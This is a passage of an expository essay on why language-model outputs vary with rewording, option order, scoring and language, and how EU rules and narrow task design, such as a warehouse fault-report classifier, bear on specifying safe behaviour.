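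Rewording does not always have a measurable effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first, and found no reliable shift in their choices after rewording. That result is an average, so individual choices may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

The order of answer options also affects results. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave 1,700 exam questions to six general language models and 14 decision models, which assign a probability to each option instead of writing an answer. Each question appeared with its options in eight orders. The table shows that individual results can change much more than the average does.

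| Work | Model | Change | Average accuracy | Individual results that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Rewording | +0.5 points | 16 percent |
| Song and colleagues | GPT-6.1-sol | Reversed options | +0.4 points | 10 percent |
| Song and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | Reversed options | +1.5 points | 36 percent |
| Song and colleagues | AutoTrust-JEV-9B | Reversed options | +0.2 points | 42 percent |

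Much of the six general models' apparent sensitivity to option order was ordinary variation between runs. When Song and colleagues asked GPT-6.1-sol each question eight times with the options in the same order, its answer changed at least once on 18 percent of questions. Across the six models, reordering the options raised the share of questions with a changed answer by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points.

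By contrast, one of the decision models, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, gave the same answer in all eight repetitions of every question. Yet when the options changed position, it gave a wrong answer at least once on 23 percent of the questions it had initially answered correctly. A repeatability test alone would not have detected this.

Models tend to change their answers most when their confidence is low. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports a rank correlation of -0.947 between accuracy and the share of answers that change with option order. A correlation of -1 would mean that the share always fell as accuracy rose. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because a model that is always right cannot change its answer. The result still suggests that an easy, narrow task should give steadier answers than a difficult exam.

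### Changes that come from the scoring

Testers can also mistake a weakness in their scoring method for a weakness in the model. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates. A common scoring method for multiple-choice questions picks the answer label with the highest probability instead of using the model's written answer, even if the model would have written a sentence before giving a label.

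With this method, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small Google model, ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates on one set of science questions. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their evidence is strong for average scores but weaker for individual answers. People checked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, and the verdict was the same every time for only 73 percent of the questions. On a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 52 percent. Anyone who claims that a model is safe on every input has to account for the questions whose verdict changed, even when the average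 score hardly changes.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) shows how a scoring problem can become a real failure. Mehta collected 140,000 answers from four models on seven tasks, using five prompt formats. Averaged over the tasks, the accuracy gap between a model's best and worst formats was 2.4 percentage points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 for Phi-4. One prompt format required answers in JSON, a standard notation for data that programs can read. Phi-4 usually wrapped its JSON in extra formatting marks, so the scoring program could read only 2.8 percent of its answers, and its accuracy in this format fell to 0.7 percent.

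A person could have read many of those answers, so the low score is a poor measure of Phi-4's knowledge. But robot control software that expected plain JSON could not have used them. Developers can fix this failure by removing the extra marks or enforcing the format, but neither fix would correct a wrong answer.

Formatting matters less in some newer models. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the share of instructions that Claude Sonnet 5 followed changed by at most 1.2 percentage points when they were written in Markdown, a simple formatting language, instead of plain text.

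### Misuse of a model without a single purpose

The AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in terms of a system's intended purpose. This definition works for a warehouse robot, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose for a user to depart from. The Act therefore has separate rules for these models, with the strictest duties for those that pose systemic risk.

Under the Act, as quoted by Emergo by UL, a consultancy for medical device makers, systemic risk comes from a model's reach or from its "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. Under this wording, providers are expected to foresee the effects of both misuse and ordinary large-scale use. Article 55 requires the providers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also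 assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models against foreseeable harms. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was to start a year later.

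According to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign the code commit to a framework that keeps systemic risks "acceptable". Like functional safety, this allows for some failures. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers models and not the systems built from them, but it asks providers to consider, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the software into which others may integrate a model. A provider might therefore have to assess what happens when a customer connects its model to a company's email, even if the provider doesn't offer that connection.

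Developers also publish usage policies that prohibit activities such as fraud, writing malware and making weapons. These policies are the closest thing to a misuse specification for a general-purpose model, but they cover only what people may not do. They don't define what the model should output when someone violates them, which a specification has to do.

### Refusal as a required output

For a prohibited request, developers can define $A(x)$ as the set of replies that refuse and give no harmful help. The specification also needs to exclude refusals of permitted requests. Otherwise a model that refused everything would satisfy it, like the robot that always stops.

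Refusal resembles the robot's mandatory stop after a camera failure, but its trigger is much harder to detect. A locksmith and a burglar can send the same question about a lock, so the developers have to either choose a reply they can accept for both people or give the model reliable information about who is asking.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of modest size, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures. A judge model sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. The label changed at least once for 18 to 28 percent of requests, depending on the model. It changed for 5 to 12 percent even at temperature zero, though some of these changes were the judge's errors. Two judge models agreed on only 89 percent of labels.

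Replies to 89 percent of the requests about copyright were unstable by Larsen's measure, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keywords, so these groups are approximate. The difference is still plausible because it is often unclear how much of a copyrighted text a model may reproduce. If the developers have not decided which output they want, training is unlikely to produce it consistently.

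Rewording a request can also change whether a model refuses it. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) examined harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. It found that some models refused one wording and answered another with the same meaning, and that the overall refusal rate did not reflect this inconsistency.

Differences between languages are larger. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text, 78.9 percent in a middle group and 43.9 percent in languages with little. Even in the last group, the researchers could tell harmful from harmless requests by examining the models' internal calculations. The models apparently represented the distinction but often did not act on it.

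A harmless reply is not always a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined replies that models gave to harmful requests in seven languages without using outside tools. Of these replies, 2 percent were harmful. But for the smaller open models, refusals made up 65.5 and 54.1 percent of replies in two languages with little training text, and many of the other replies came from models that could not understand or answer the request. A test that counts only harmful replies would count these failures as safe behaviour, although a later version that understood the language better might answer the same requests.

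Most of these refusal results come from small or medium-sized open models, so the percentages are a poor guide to the leading commercial ones. The results still show that a developer who specifies refusal in English has to test it separately in every language the model accepts.

### Replacing the definition or narrowing the task

One response to these results is to give up the strict definition for language models. Nobody can list the conditions in $X$ or write down $A(x)$ for every request, and existing models violate any strict requirement in researchers' tests. A developer could instead claim, for example, that fewer than one reply in 10,000 gives harmful help, or that the remaining risk is acceptable given how severe the harm could be.

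Replacing "for every input" with a bound on the failure rate avoids a guarantee that no model can meet. But the bound holds only for the kind of use that testers sampled, and the use of a general-purpose model changes whenever someone builds a new product on it. People who want harmful help also choose their wording deliberately, so their prompts may not resemble the sample. Testers still have to specify which replies count as failures.

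The other response is to keep the definition and narrow the task. If a model may return only a few fixed outputs, developers can state in advance which are acceptable and compare them without a judge. They can also keep the prompt fixed, so that sensitivity to option order and formatting matters much less in operation because users cannot change either. Conventional software around the model can enforce rules that the model might break. The definition would then apply to the whole function, as with the robot's protective stop, even if the model alone could not meet it.

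The first response is more convincing for an open-ended assistant, because the assistant's developers cannot state the requirement it would have to meet. A fair test of the second response requires a narrower task.

### Sorting maintenance reports

Suppose warehouse workers type short reports about faulty robots, and a language model sorts each report into one of five categories:

| Category | What happens next |
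|---|---|
| Brakes or steering | The robot stops work until a technician inspects it |
| Cameras or sensors | The robot stops work until a technician inspects it |
| Battery | A technician checks it the same day |
| Body or load platform | It waits for the next routine service |
| Unclear | A person reads the report |

Two technicians can set the right answers before the test by labeling a set of reports. They need rules for awkward cases, such as choosing the more urgent category when a report mentions both squealing brakes and a dented panel. Reports in other languages, jokes and shopping lists belong in "unclear". The text box still accepts anything, but the developers can now state an acceptable output for every input.

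The developers can then use constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that could not continue one of the permitted answers, so the model can return only the five category names. Two answers have the same meaning exactly when they name the same category. This also prevents most forms of misuse. Someone who types a request for dangerous instructions into the form gets back only a category, so the developers do not have to specify refusals for this model.

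Restricting the output can make a model less accurate. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that simply asking open models for a format such as JSON substantially reduced their performance, while most recent closed models lost little or nothing. Letting a model reason freely before it formats its answer recovered most of the loss. The developers could therefore let the model write a few sentences first and restrict only the category at the end.

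A model can repeatedly choose the same category and still be wrong. In the closest experiment on repeatability, *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues had ten models sort 200 sentences from film reviews into five categories from "very negative" to "very positive". Reversing the numbers assigned to the categories changed between 8.5 and 19.5 percent of the results, and moving the worked examples in the prompt changed between 13.5 and 61.5 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute all of these changes to the numbering and the position of the examples because they used temperature zero, although hosted models can give different outputs for the same prompt even at that setting.

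Maintenance reports may give steadier results, because brakes and batteries are easier to tell apart than "negative" and "very negative". *Maya a1* (2026) is closer to maintenance reports in that respect, as it tested a decision model on 270 texts with 12 topics. The model was right 92.7 percent of the time, but 10.7 percent of its answers changed at least once when the topics were put in 24 different orders.

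The developers can use this sensitivity to catch some errors. They could run each report through the model five times, reordering the categories so that each appears once in every position, and send the report to a person if the answers differ. If the answers differed for 10 percent of 50 reports a day, someone would have to read five. Other errors would remain, since Song and colleagues found that even answers that stayed the same in all eight orders were frequently wrong.

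The most serious error is filing a brake fault under "body or load platform", because the robot then keeps working. To show with 95 percent confidence that this happens to fewer than one in 1,000 brake reports, testers need about 3,000 brake reports without such an error. If 2 percent of reports concern brakes, collecting the necessary 150,000 reports would take more than eight years at 50 a day.

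A simple rule in conventional software reduces how accurate the model must be. If a report contains "brake", "steering" or another listed word, the robot stops work whatever category the model assigns. Engineers can verify this rule completely. If nine out of ten brake reports contain a listed word, the model could misfile one in 100 of the others and the overall rate would still be one in 1,000. Testers would have to measure the model's error rate on reports without the listed words, such as "it keeps rolling after I let go of the lever", since these are probably the hardest to classify.

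The strict definition then holds for part of the function. The output is always one of five categories, and a report with a listed word always stops the robot. The same report should also get the same category each time if the machine and software version stay the same and there are no random choices. The claim that an unusual description of a brake fault will reach a technician remains statistical.

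Misuse can weaken even what the rule guarantees. The word list also stops a robot when someone writes "brakes fine, panel dented", and workers then have to carry boxes by hand until the technician arrives. They may learn to avoid the word "brake". If they write "a bit slow to stop" instead, the model will have to catch more of the serious reports. The developers would have to watch for such phrases, add them to the list, and repeat their tests on the reports that the list still misses.
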